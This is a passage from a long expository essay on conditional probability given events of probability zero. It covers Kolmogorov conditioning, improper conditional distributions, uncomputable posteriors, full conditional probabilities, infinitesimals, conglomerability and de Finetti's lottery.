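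This is a strong objection to an agent that chooses its variable after seeing the result, because it could then justify almost any posterior. The objection is much weaker against an agent that fixes the variable in advance, because that agent has a plan for a single family, and Rescorla's converse theorem shows that such a plan is not open to a Dutch book. The theory does not help an agent that receives only the report "X = Y".

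### Events with probability zero given themselves

Some families cause a worse problem. Suppose a point is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and for every countable set of points the agent will learn whether the set contains the chosen point. A single point is a countable set, so the agent will learn exactly which point was chosen, and we would expect the agent to become certain of it.

Yet every event in this family has probability 0 or 1, because the family contains only countable sets, which have length 0, and their complements, which have length 1. A plan to ignore the news and keep the uniform distribution therefore satisfies the integral equation, since both sides are 0 when B has probability 0 and P(A) when B has probability 1. Regular conditional distributions for this problem are unique up to a null set, so all of them equal the uniform distribution almost everywhere. An agent that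 keeps the uniform distribution after learning that the point is 0.3 gives "the point is 0.3" probability zero.

The sensible plan of becoming certain of the observed point violates the condition that new probabilities depend only on what the agent learns. Under this plan, the new probability of "the point is below 1/2" would be 1 for some points and 0 for others, so it would depend on which half the point was in. But "the point is below 1/2" is not in the family, because neither it nor its negation is countable. Formally, the agent hasn't learned whether it is true, even though the exact point determines the answer.

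A regular conditional distribution is proper at an outcome if every event in the family that occurred gets probability 1, and improper there otherwise. Seidenfeld and colleagues call it maximally improper if, at almost every outcome, some event that occurred gets probability 0. They give two more natural examples, both about an endless series of fair coin tosses:

- Tail events are those that no finite number of tosses can affect, such as "heads comes up infinitely often". An agent that learns all of them learns the whole sequence except for finitely many tosses, but gives the set of sequences it has narrowed things down to a probability of zero.
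- Symmetric events are those that stay the same when finitely many tosses swap places. The same thing happens if the agent learns all of these.

In both cases, theorems known as 0–1 laws show that every event in the family has probability 0 or 1, so keeping the prior again satisfies the integral equation. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Remarks on the theory of conditional probability*, says the standard theory in effect requires such an event to have probability 0 given itself, almost everywhere.

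For ordinary measurements, a regular conditional distribution is improper only on a null set. A family of events is countably generated if it can be built from a countable list of events. The family for a gauge reading R, for example, can be built from the events "R is below p/q" for all whole numbers p and q. A regular conditional distribution treats each event on the list correctly except on some null set. Countably many null sets together form a null set, so the distribution is proper almost everywhere. *0-1 Laws for Regular Conditional Distributions* (Berti and Rigo, 2007) shows the converse: if the distribution is proper almost everywhere, the family is countably generated, apart from a null event.

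Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that improper conditional distributions cannot serve as coherent degrees of belief. Rescorla accepts the mathematics but denies that it matters much for real agents, since only a mind able to consider uncountably many propositions at once could grasp one of the families that produce these distributions. He also says that scientific models of learning use only countably generated families. This is a good defence of Kolmogorov conditioning as a rule for reading instruments. But as a general account of learning, Kolmogorov conditioning still gives an absurd answer when an agent learns the exact point through one of the families that produce improper distributions.

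An agent with the absurd plan can also be Dutch booked, which bears on the converse Dutch book theorem. After the agent learns that the point is 0.3, a bookmaker can ask it to give away a ticket that pays 1 if the point is 0.3. The agent gives this probability zero, so it agrees and loses 1, and it would lose 1 in the same way at any other point. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, therefore propose a stricter norm and prove both a Dutch book theorem and a converse for it. According to Rescorla, the norm requires the plan to be proper almost everywhere.

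Rescorla's original theorem excludes this bet through a technical condition on the bookmaker's strategy. He defends the condition by arguing that without it the bookmaker might be unable to tell that he had won, and that a loss nobody can detect is not a sure loss. This argument is hard to accept here, because anyone who knows that the point is 0.3 knows that a ticket on 0.3 has won. He later argues, more convincingly, that an agent cannot both become certain that the point is 0.3 and give it probability zero, so it cannot carry out an improper plan.

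Even for a countably generated family, there may be no single plan that is proper at every outcome. This happens for some variables whose set of possible values is very irregular. Every regular conditional distribution then fails to be proper at some outcomes. These outcomes lie in a null set, but Rescorla points out that they can matter to an agent that makes mistakes. The agent may be sure that none of them will occur but still think that it might come to believe that one has. In the usual statistical model, where the data are a separate quantity from the unknown, a plan that is proper everywhere always exists.

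Giving up the integral equation wouldn't remove the exceptions. A theorem by D. Ramachandran implies that, for countably generated families in ordinary spaces, if any proper plan exists, then so does one that satisfies the equation. In *A Notion of Conditional Probability and Some of Its Consequences*, Berti, Dreassi and Rigo instead keep propriety and drop the condition that new probabilities depend measurably on what the agent learns.

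### Conditional distributions that no program can compute

An agent that runs on a computer also has to calculate its posterior. A distribution is computable if a program can draw samples from it to any required accuracy. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no single program can take every computable joint distribution and observed value and return the conditional distribution, however long it runs.

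Their simplest example starts with a fair coin. After tails, a number X is uniform between 0 and 1. After heads, X is picked from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. The first fraction on the list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Each fraction has positive probability under heads and probability zero under tails, so if X is a fraction, the ratio formula gives heads a posterior of 1. For almost every other value of X, the integral equation gives heads a posterior of 0.

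A program receives X digit by digit, and after any finite number of digits X could still be either a fraction or an irrational number. If the program outputs that the posterior is above 0.9, or that it is below 0.1, it does so after reading finitely many digits, and the answer is wrong for some other numbers that begin with the same digits. So no program can compute the posterior, even if it is allowed to fail on a set of values with probability 0. However, a program can approximate the posterior with an average error as small as we like.

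This posterior jumps at every point, but Ackerman and colleagues show that a posterior can vary continuously with the data and still be uncomputable. They construct a pair of computable variables whose conditional distribution has a continuous version, but a program that could compute it could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The construction encodes the halting times of all programs in the conditional distribution while keeping the joint distribution computable. They then smooth the example so that the conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable but still uncomputable. *Conditional measure and the violation of Van Lambalgen’s theorem for Martin-Löf randomness* (2015) gives a simpler construction of a computable distribution with an uncomputable conditional distribution.

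A short argument shows why a universal conditioning program must fail. For any joint distribution of X and Y and any value x, we can remove any probability at exactly X = x with only a tiny adjustment, then place one millionth of the total there, with any distribution for Y we choose. The new joint distribution is almost indistinguishable from the old one, but given X = x, Y now has the distribution we chose. Examining the joint distribution to finite accuracy therefore gives a program no information about the conditional distribution at x.

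Ackerman and colleagues showed that, for distributions with a unique continuous disintegration, conditioning is exactly as hard as finding the limit of an arbitrary convergent sequence from its terms. An agent can produce approximations that approach the right posterior, but in general it cannot tell how close they are. Solomonoff's predictions have a similar defect, but his prior is itself uncomputable, whereas here the agent starts with a distribution it can simulate.

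Conditioning is computable in several common cases, such as when the observation is discrete or when the data have a suitable conditional density that a program can calculate. Symmetry can also help, as in models where the order of the observations doesn't matter.

Noise is probably the most useful of these conditions. Suppose that the agent observes S = X + E, where the error E is independent of everything else and has a known, bounded density p that a program can calculate. The posterior of an event A is then

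P(A given S = s) = [average of p(s − X) over the outcomes in A] / [average of p(s − X) over all outcomes],

where outcomes outside A count as zero in the first average. A program can estimate both averages as accurately as it needs to by using the joint distribution alone. It never has to condition on an exact value of X.

In the coin example, suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the list of fractions starts with 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and continues in order of denominator. A reading of 0.50 gives heads a posterior of about 0.95, because 1/2 alone has half the probability under heads. A reading of 0.45 gives heads a posterior of about 0.0003, because every fraction near it comes late in the list. A slight change in either reading would change its posterior only slightly.

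An agent can still learn from measurements despite these results, because real instruments have errors. But the results do mean that no probabilistic programming language can condition every model on every exact value. Adding artificial noise doesn't solve this problem in the coin example, because at most readings very close to 0.50 it gives an answer completely different from the exact posterior.

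A computable posterior can also take too long to compute. If an agent learns the output of a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, the ratio formula defines the agent's posterior over inputs, and a program could compute it by trying every input. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no program can even sample from that posterior in a reasonable time.

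## Conditional probability defined for every possible event

An agent that learns only that X = Y cannot update using Kolmogorov's theory, because the theory requires it to specify which variable it observed. Karl Popper, Alfréd Rényi, Bruno de Finetti and others took conditional probability as the basic notion. In their theories, P(A given B) depends only on the events A and B, and can have a value even when P(B) is zero. A full conditional probability has a value for every condition B except the empty event, which contains no possibilities.

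### The axioms

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses three axioms, which are essentially Rényi's:

- P(B given B) = 1.
- If A₁ and A₂ cannot both occur, P(A₁ or A₂ given B) = P(A₁ given B) + P(A₂ given B).
- If A is part of B and B is part of C, P(A given C) = P(A given B) × P(B given C).

The unconditional probability of A is its probability given the set of all possibilities. When C is that set, the last axiom, known as the chain rule, becomes the ratio formula with both sides multiplied by P(B). This equation does not determine P(A given B) when P(B) is zero.

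But the chain rule also connects null events to each other. Let a, b and c be three points that a dart could hit. Suppose the agent considers a and b equally likely given that the dart hit a or b, and c twice as likely as b given that it hit b or c. By the chain rule, the probabilities of a, b and c given that it hit one of the three must then be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the probabilities of a and c given that it hit a or c must be 1/3 and 2/3.

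These links depend on the agent being able to condition on larger events as well as smaller ones. In an example from Halpern, an agent faces four possibilities and has conditional probabilities only for certain pairs. It considers 1 and 2 equally likely, 3 twice as likely as 1, 4 as likely as 3, and 2 twice as likely as 4. The last three judgements make 2 four times as likely as 1, which contradicts the first. Yet the agent breaks no axiom, because no pair contains another pair and so the chain rule doesn't constrain these probabilities. If the agent must also condition on the set of all four possibilities, no values for the added conditional probabilities satisfy the axioms.

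### Popper, Rényi, and de Finetti and Dubins

| Version | What has a probability | What the agent can condition on | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Sentences | Every sentence | Finite |
| Rényi, 1955 | Sets | A chosen family of non-empty sets | Countable |
| Rényi, later books | Sets | The same, but with no null events | Countable |
| De Finetti and Dubins | Sets | Every non-empty set in the domain | Finite |

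Popper's sentences are built from simpler ones with "and" and "not". He derived the logic of these words from six conditions on probabilities, without assuming any of it. For example, he proved that replacing "A and B" with "B and A" never changes a probability. Under his axioms, every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction. An agent that learns A and later learns "not A" would therefore give every sentence probability 1. Easwaran concludes that Popper's system does not help an agent that has to take back something it learned. Popper's language also has no infinite "or", so it cannot express countable additivity.

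Rényi wanted to make sense of distributions with an infinite total. In his theory, the set of all possibilities need not be among the conditions, so there may be no unconditional probabilities. Suppose a lottery over the whole numbers counts each number equally and allows conditioning only on finite sets. The probability of an even number is then 1/2 given the first ten numbers and 1/3 given the set {1, 2, 3}, but there is no unconditional probability of an even number. The same idea covers improper priors, which are prior densities with an infinite integral. Under a constant density over all real numbers, the range from 0 to 1 has no unconditional probability, but its probability is 1/10 given that the quantity lies between 0 and 10.

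In his later books, Rényi added the requirement that every condition have positive probability given any larger condition. He could then prove that the probability of A given B is always the size of "A and B" divided by the size of B, using a single measure of size, such as a count of numbers or an area. But this requirement rules out conditioning on null events. His earlier theory allows several measures of size, so an agent can use area for regions of the plane and length for line segments, which have no area.

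De Finetti and Lester Dubins kept ordinary probabilities, gave up countable additivity, and allowed every non-empty event as a condition. Dubins proved that every finitely additive probability agrees with some full conditional probability. He also showed that an agent can start with conditional probabilities for a smaller family of conditions and extend them to all the rest. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, says that this extension result covers every disintegration. An agent with a plan for each gauge reading can therefore keep that plan and add conditional probabilities for all other non-empty events.

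Under a full conditional probability, every event has probability 1 given itself. This includes the tail events of an infinite sequence of coin tosses, for which Kolmogorov conditioning gave the absurd value 0. The improvement comes from giving up countable additivity.

Dubins's proof shows that the function exists without constructing it. It relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory which says that certain sets exist without describing them. Easwaran argues that an object whose existence we can prove only in this way cannot matter to what anyone should believe. He adds that a full conditional probability for all subsets of a sphere would yield the sets in the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which someone cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. This is a serious objection to the claim that an agent has an answer for every subset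 of a sphere. But an agent with a short list of conditions can often write its answers down, and on a finite set it always can.

### Layers on a finite set

Suppose a coin can land heads or tails, or come to rest on its left edge or its right edge, or roll into a drain. The agent could have three probability distributions, in a fixed order:

1. Heads 1/2, tails 1/2.
2. Left edge 1/3, right edge 2/3.
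3. Drain 1.

To condition on an event, the agent finds the first distribution that gives the event a positive probability and applies the ratio formula to that distribution. The first distribution gives "left edge or right edge" probability zero, so the agent uses the second and gets 1/3 for the left edge. Given "heads or left edge", the agent can use the first distribution, and heads has probability 1.

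John Kemeny showed in 1955 that on a finite set all of Popper's conditional probabilities have this form. Halpern recovers the layers one at a time. The first layer consists of the probabilities given the smallest event with probability 1, which here is "heads or tails". He then conditions on everything outside that event, finds the smallest event that now has probability 1, and continues until nothing is left. Halpern compares the layers to a list of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on one hypothesis until it sees something to which that hypothesis gave probability zero, and then moves to the next.

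Following Roger Myerson, game theorists call a full conditional probability on a finite set a conditional probability system. They use it to represent a player's beliefs after a move the player thought would not happen. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a more general idea, the lexicographic probability system, in which the layers may overlap. The agent compares two bets by their expected utilities in the first layer, moves to the second layer only if they tie, and so on.

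Overlapping layers can express preferences that conditional probabilities can't. Suppose the first layer gives heads and tails 1/2 each and the second gives heads 1. The agent then prefers a bet that pays 1 on heads to a bet that pays 1 on tails. But if the bet on tails pays 1.01, the agent prefers it, because its expected payoff is higher under the first layer. For this agent, heads is more likely than tails, but by less than any positive real number.

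### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another way to describe the coin is to give each edge an infinitesimal probability, positive but below every positive real number. Leave out the drain, and suppose that the coin lands on its left edge with an infinitesimal probability e, on its right edge with probability 2e, and heads or tails with probability (1 − 3e)/2 each. The event "the coin landed on an edge" has probability 3e, which is not zero, so the ordinary ratio formula applies:

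P(left given edge) = e/3e = 1/3, and P(right given edge) = 2e/3e = 2/3.

The infinitesimal cancels, leaving real numbers. But given "heads or left edge", heads has probability (1 − 3e)/(1 − e), which is infinitesimally less than 1. The closest real number, called the standard part, is 1, the same answer as before.

Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous by constructing the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers and obey the same rules of arithmetic. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used the hyperreals to model a dart that lands uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave every point the same infinitesimal probability, and gave each interval a probability that differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal. Given that the dart hit 1/4 or 3/4, each of those two points then has probability 1/2.

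Many philosophers want every possible event to have a positive probability, a requirement called regularity. One argument for it is that an agent that gives the edges probability zero should be willing to accept a bet that loses it 100 if the coin lands on an edge and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that uses the infinitesimal probabilities refuses this bet, because its expected value is −300e. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, replies that the bet need not worry the first agent much, since that agent gives probability zero to losing. Accepting the bet is less bad than accepting a Dutch book, but an agent that regards the edges as possible still has a reason to refuse, and its real-valued probabilities do not reflect that reason.

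### How far these descriptions are equivalent

Any assignment of infinitesimal probabilities produces conditional probabilities of Popper's kind if we take the standard part of each ratio. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that we can get all of Popper's conditional probabilities this way, and concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing".

Halpern proves a similar theorem but rejects McGee's conclusion, because taking standard parts discards information. Suppose one agent gives heads 1/2 + e and tails 1/2 − e, where e is a positive infinitesimal, and another gives them 1/2 each. Their conditional probabilities have the same standard parts, but only the first agent prefers a bet on heads to an equal bet on tails. On a finite set, infinitesimals correspond to layers that may overlap, while full conditional probabilities correspond to layers that don't. Halpern is right that the lost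 information matters to an agent choosing between bets, but McGee's equivalence is enough for an agent that only wants to know what to believe after a surprise.

Some conditional probabilities on infinite sets cannot be represented with layers. Halpern credits Robert Stalnaker with an example based on a lottery over the whole numbers. Every finite set has unconditional probability zero, but conditional on any finite set, each number in it is equally likely. A layer that handled the finite sets would need to give every whole number the same positive real probability, which is impossible. The lottery can be represented with infinitesimals, by giving each number an infinitesimal probability e and each set of n numbers probability n times e.

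In another of Halpern's examples, the highest number in any finite set has probability 1 given that set. The layer for 8 must then come before the layer for 7, the layer for 9 before the layer for 8, and so on without end, so the agent has no first layer among them to start from.

Wolfgang Spohn proved that such cases don't arise if the probabilities given every condition are countably additive, although there may then be infinitely many layers. But this requirement excludes some natural opinions about the dart. Suppose the agent considers any two points equally likely given that the dart hit one of them, and then conditions on the dart having hit one of the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By the chain rule, all these points are equally likely, so each has probability zero, as in a fair infinite lottery. The agent's probabilities given this condition are therefore only finitely additive,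 even though the uniform distribution it started with is countably additive.

Halpern describes a system of countably additive layers for the dart. The uniform distribution comes first, followed by a separate layer for each point, in some order. Given that the dart hit 1/4 or 3/4, the agent is certain that it hit whichever point comes earlier in the order. This system satisfies the axioms, but it is hard to think of a reason to prefer one order to another.

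Infinitesimals remain more general than layers even when a form of countable additivity is required. Halpern gives an infinite list of possibilities the probabilities 1/2 + e, 1/4 − e, 1/8 + e/2, 1/16 − e/2 and so on. An agent with these probabilities prefers a bet that pays 1 on the second possibility, worth 1/4 − e, to one that pays 4 on the fourth, worth 1/4 − 2e. No sequence of layers reproduces all the agent's preferences, because some multiples of e are negative and a layer cannot contain negative probabilities. Adding a multiple of the first layer would normally remove the negative values, but here the first layer's probabilities shrink faster along the list than the multiples of e, so no multiple is large enough.

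### Williamson's infinite run of heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot secure regularity. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so p = q/2. Williamson also holds that p = q, because both events are endless runs of heads that differ only in when they begin. It follows that p = p/2, so p must be zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

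Ruth Weintraub replied that it begs the question to assume that events with the same structure have the same probability, and Colin Howson denied that the structures are the same. A defender of infinitesimals can say that the later run is twice as probable (q = 2p), because it is also compatible with the sequence in which the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the probability of an endless run depend on which toss the run starts from. A similar problem arises with a dart that hits a circle. Suppose we mark a starting point on the circle and the points 1, 2, 3 and so on radians further round. These points are all different, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the set by one radian removes the starting point and adds no new points. If the starting point has a positive probability, the rotated set must be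 less probable than the original. An agent that insists on regularity therefore cannot also give every set of points the same probability as its rotations.

Full conditional probabilities with real values avoid Williamson's argument, since p and q can both be zero while "every toss lands heads" still has probability 1/2 given "every toss from the second onwards lands heads". However, Dorr's Eternal Coin produces a similar conflict between symmetries even for these probabilities, because it concerns the relative odds of two events with probability zero.

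### Are the infinitesimal values arbitrary?

Alexander Pruss has raised two problems with using hyperreal numbers as probabilities. In 2013, he showed that for any system of hyperreal numbers, some set of possibilities is so large that some possible events must still have probability zero. Thomas Hofweber answered that we can choose the number system to suit the problem, because for any given set of possibilities, some system is large enough to give every possible event a positive probability. This seems a sufficient reply, since an agent does not need to use the same number system for every problem it could face.

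Pruss's other objection, that the infinitesimal values are arbitrary, is harder to answer. The agent could have used 7e for the coin's left edge and 14e for its right edge. The probabilities given an edge landing would still be 1/3 and 2/3, and no possible observation would favour either choice.

Halpern's results show that on a finite set the choice of the infinitesimal e doesn't affect preferences between bets with real-valued prizes, but it can affect other things, such as whether two events are independent. Suppose each of two coins lands on its edge with probability e. The two events are independent if both happen with probability e², but not if both happen with probability e³. Yet agents with these two assignments would make the same choices between all bets with real-valued prizes. To address this, Halpern defines independence approximately, so that infinitesimal differences don't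 count.

The size of e may therefore be a harmless convention, like a choice of units. The ratio of 1 to 2 between the edges is not, because it determines what the agent believes after the coin lands on an edge, and the agent's real-valued probabilities don't determine this ratio. An agent that knows how the coin's edges are shaped may have good grounds for it. Without this knowledge, the agent's answer is as arbitrary as Pruss says.

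### Earman's case that the relief is temporary

Earman argues that regularity and full conditional probabilities offer "only temporary relief". As with the drawer of coins, conditionalising creates zero probabilities even for an agent that began with none. If the agent sees the coin on its edge, then finds that it was mistaken and the coin shows heads, the ratio formula again gives 0/0.

The same applies to a full conditional probability. Once the agent has learned F, its new probability of A given B is its old probability of A given "B and F". This has no value if B and F cannot both occur. The agent can then adopt a new full conditional probability, but it needs some way to choose one, and it will lose that one too at the next observation.

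Earman's argument that the relief is temporary applies only to an agent that may become certain of something false. If everything the agent learns is true, its observations can all occur together, so "B and F" is never empty when B is the next observation. The original full conditional probability then gives an answer after every finite series of observations, even when an observation had probability zero given the earlier ones.

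Such an agent could store its original conditional probabilities. When it finds that it was wrong about the edge, it can drop that observation and condition the original function on heads alone. But the theory has no rule for which of two conflicting observations to drop.

The agent could also avoid becoming certain. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers an observation that changes the probabilities of the events in a partition without making any of them certain. The new probability of A is the sum of its old probabilities given each event, weighted by the new probabilities of those events. If a glimpse in poor light raises the probability of "the coin landed on an edge" to 0.99, the left edge gets 0.33, the right edge 0.66, and heads and tails 0.005 each. The agent can still change its mind if a closer look shows heads. Earman thinks that requiring an agent never to become certain of anything gives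 a "very crabbed account of learning from experience". That seems too harsh for readings from fallible instruments, which should leave the agent with some doubt.

A plain probability generally has many full conditional extensions, and Earman's stronger objection is that advice to pick one is empty unless it says which. He also points out that nobody has worked out how to extend these methods to quantum probabilities, which have different rules of conditioning.

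### Inertial updating

Under the rule that Dominiak and colleagues call inertial updating, the agent moves to the closest belief that fits the evidence. Choosing an extension then means choosing how to measure the distance between beliefs.

Some distances lead to Bayes' rule whenever the evidence E has positive probability. The agent can supplement them with a backup distribution μ*, applying Bayes' rule to μ* when E has probability zero. If the prior gives heads and tails 1/2 each and μ* gives the left edge 1/3 and the right edge 2/3, this produces the first two layers of the coin. Dominiak and colleagues show that a suitable distance can produce any of Myerson's conditional probability systems.

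Other distances depart from Bayes' rule even when the observed event has positive probability and the rule applies. With Euclidean distance, the agent divides the probability of the excluded states equally among those that remain. After learning "heads or left edge", it splits the 1/2 from tails between them, so heads rises to only 3/4 and the left edge gets 1/4, whereas the ratio formula gives heads probability 1. Choosing a distance therefore isn't easier than choosing a full conditional probability, and it adds rules that an agent would need special reasons to follow.

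### Agreement between two agents

Two agents with the same plain probabilities can extend them differently to probabilities conditional on null events. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior and their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) replace knowledge with certainty, meaning probability 1, and show how agreement can then fail after a null event.

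In their example there are four possibilities, a, b, c and d, and Alice and Bob both begin certain of d. Alice will learn whether the truth is in {a, d} or in {b, c}. Bob will learn only whether the truth is d. If Alice learns {b, c}, she will be certain of b, and if Bob learns {a, b, c}, he will be certain of c.

If b is true, Alice gives b probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0. Alice is certain of b, so she is certain that Bob has learned {a, b, c}, which he learns if b is true. Bob is certain of c, so he is certain that Alice has learned {b, c}, which she learns if c is true. Although they disagree completely about b, each is therefore certain of the other's probability for it, certain that the other is certain, and so on.

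No single full conditional probability could describe both of them. If c has probability 1 given {a, b, c}, the chain rule requires it to have probability 1 given {b, c}, but Alice gives it probability 0 given {b, c}. So sharing a prior is not enough if the agents may observe an event that had prior probability zero.

Yang and Brandenburger prove that agreement returns under three conditions, which do not include a common prior:

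- Each agent is certain of its own probabilities.
- If an agent would be certain of an event after learning something, that event is itself among the things it can learn.
- The agents have the same probabilities given the smallest event, among those containing the true possibility, on which both can condition.

Alice violates the condition about certainty. Her conditional probabilities are finer-grained than her information, because she becomes certain of b even though {b} is not among the things she can learn.

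### Conglomerability in large partitions

A full conditional probability gives the great circle a single distribution, whichever family of circles it belongs to. The sphere also illustrates a drawback of this. If the agent measures regions of the sphere by area and curves by length, as Rényi's earlier theory allows, the point is uniformly distributed on every great circle.

Myrvold's objection to this distribution applies here. The point has a probability of about 0.71 of being closer to the equator than to a pole, but this falls to 1/2 whichever great circle through the poles the agent learns that the point is on. This violates conglomerability, the requirement that an event's probability lie within the range of its conditional probabilities over a partition. (Strictly, the circles form a partition only if we assign the poles to one of them.)

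As Rescorla's theorem predicts, a bookmaker can profit from this by selling the agent a ticket on the event for 0.71 and buying it back for 0.50 after the agent learns the circle.

Using the cosine distribution on these circles instead would remove the problem for this pair of poles. But each circle also passes through many other pairs of opposite points, and most of those pairs would require a different distribution on the same circle. Easwaran describes a way to choose one distribution for each circle. The agent uses the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, to put all the points of the sphere in a certain order. On each great circle, it uses the cosine distribution whose pole is the earliest point on that circle. For any pair of poles, the resulting distributions are wrong only on a null set of circles. But this method covers only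 partitions into great circles through a pair of poles.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) that failures of this kind are very general. Let κ be an uncountable size. If a probability is countably additive but not κ-additive, so that additivity fails for some uncountable collection of events, then its conditional probabilities, in the sense of de Finetti and Dubins, violate conglomerability in some partition with at most κ members. The theorem assumes that enough events have probabilities and that κ is not a weakly inaccessible cardinal, which is a special kind of infinite size. They had shown in 1984 that merely finitely additive probabilities have this problem in countable partitions.

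An agent with a uniform distribution over an interval therefore can't avoid the problem by requiring countable additivity. It can let its conditional probabilities depend on a partition, as Kolmogorov did, or assign a single conditional probability to each pair of events and accept that some partitions will violate conglomerability. Easwaran prefers to include the partition, arguing that an experiment always comes with a set of possible results. This is convincing for experiments, but it doesn't tell an agent that learns only "X = Y" which partition to use.

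The theorem also weakens one argument for countable additivity, that countable additivity protects an agent from such failures. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) discusses the objection that the reasons for countable additivity also lead to complete additivity, under which the union of any number of events with probability zero has probability zero. But complete additivity would rule out the uniform distribution over an interval, where each point has probability zero and the whole interval has probability 1.

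## Finitely additive beliefs that every observation would move the same way

In the great-circle example, the agent could foresee that its probability that the point was closer to the equator would drop from 0.71 to 1/2, whichever circle it learned about. Every possible observation in that example had probability zero. An agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive can also foresee that every possible observation would move a probability the same way, even when the observations are whole numbers that each have positive probability, so that the ratio formula applies to each.

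### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti's lottery is the fair lottery over the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero. By finite additivity, every finite set of numbers also has probability zero, so the number drawn has more than a trillion digits with probability 1. Fairness doesn't determine the probability of many infinite sets. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, mentions that Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan found various ways to assign the remaining probabilities, including one that gives the even numbers probability 1/2.

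De Finetti argued that if a uniform distribution over ten tickets and a uniform density over an interval are permissible, then a uniform distribution over the whole numbers should be too. Countable additivity rules this out and requires the agent to put nearly all its probability on some finite set of numbers, even if it has no evidence in favour of those numbers. De Finetti thought it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral", should have this effect.

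Leonard Savage took the same side. His axioms about preferences between acts lead only to a finitely additive probability. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reports that he knew "of no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity" and thought that uniform distributions over the whole numbers, the line and the plane seem natural to many people. Villegas showed in 1964 that an extra continuity axiom makes Savage's probabilities countably additive, but someone who doubts countable additivity can also doubt that axiom.

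This is a good argument against treating countable additivity as a matter of logic, but a weaker argument that anyone should hold the beliefs in the lottery example. Every physical process for picking a number needs time or space to produce a large one, so an agent that learns only that someone picked a number has some reason to think smaller numbers more likely.

### An event that will occur, but not by any given trial

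Kolmogorov's remark about null events in a long series of trials makes sense if a lottery of this kind picks the trial on which the event occurs. The probability that the event occurs within the first million trials is then zero, but the event is certain to occur eventually, because the lottery always picks some trial.

Vovk proves that such beliefs are consistent with the five axioms that Kolmogorov had stated before making the remark. The beliefs conflict with his sixth, a continuity axiom that is equivalent to countable additivity given the other five. For any fixed number of trials, the agent makes the same predictions as someone certain that the event will never occur, and it can treat the trials as independent. Kolmogorov's example was an observer who stops at the event's first occurrence, on trial n, and so observes a frequency of 1/n.

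*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) proves that a merely finitely additive probability can assign the same probability as a countably additive one to every event that finitely many observations settle, and differ from it only on events that depend on infinitely many observations.

### Dubins's example

Lester Dubins found a troubling consequence of the lottery and described it to de Finetti in a personal communication. A screen will display a whole number X. Under hypothesis E, a machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and displays the number of tosses, so that X = i has probability 2^(−i). Under not-E, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery, so X = i has probability 0. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Then

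P(X = i) = 1/2 × 2^(−i) + 1/2 × 0 = 2^(−(i+1)),

P(E given X = i) = [1/2 × 2^(−i)] / 2^(−(i+1)) = 1.

If the screen shows 3, which had probability 1/16, the agent becomes certain of E. The same happens if the screen shows 500, although a coin has only a 1 in 2^500 chance of landing heads for the first time on the 500th toss. The agent can work out before looking that any number will raise its probability for E from 1/2 to 1. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996. The agent would become just as certain if its prior for E were one in a billion.

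The probabilities of the possible displays are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The other half belongs to the lottery as a whole but to none of its individual numbers, so the ratio formula gives the lottery probability 0 when the agent conditions on any number.

The agent can lose money this way. Suppose it pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the number comes from the lottery. After it sees the number, it considers the ticket worthless and sells it back for 0.01. It has lost 0.49, whatever the number was.

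Howson thinks that giving E a probability of 1/2 while foreseeing that one will become certain about E comes very close to a contradiction. De Finetti replied that such results appear whenever we pass from the finite to the infinite, and are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also warned against too quickly reading P(A given B) as the agent's opinion of A after learning B, and proposed rules for betting on E that don't rely on these conditional probabilities. Becoming accustomed to the results doesn't prevent an agent that follows the ratio formula from losing 0.49.

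### How widely conglomerability fails

In symbols, conglomerability in a countable partition B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on requires that

inf P(A given Bᵢ) ≤ P(A) ≤ sup P(A given Bᵢ),

where inf is the largest number that none of the conditional probabilities falls below, and sup is the smallest that none of them exceeds. In Dubins's example, the conditional probabilities of E are all 1, so both limits are 1, but P(E) is 1/2. Under countable additivity, P(A) is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the Bᵢ. These weights add up to 1, so P(A) cannot lie outside the range. Without countable additivity, the weights may add up to less than 1.

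Paul Lévy gave another example using a pair of whole numbers (i, j). The agent gives each pair probability zero, both initially and given any infinite set of pairs. If it learns that i is 5, only five of the remaining pairs have j no greater than i, so it becomes certain that j is larger. Likewise, if it learns that j is 5, it becomes certain that i is larger. No prior probability for "j is larger" is consistent with both the partition by i and the partition by j.

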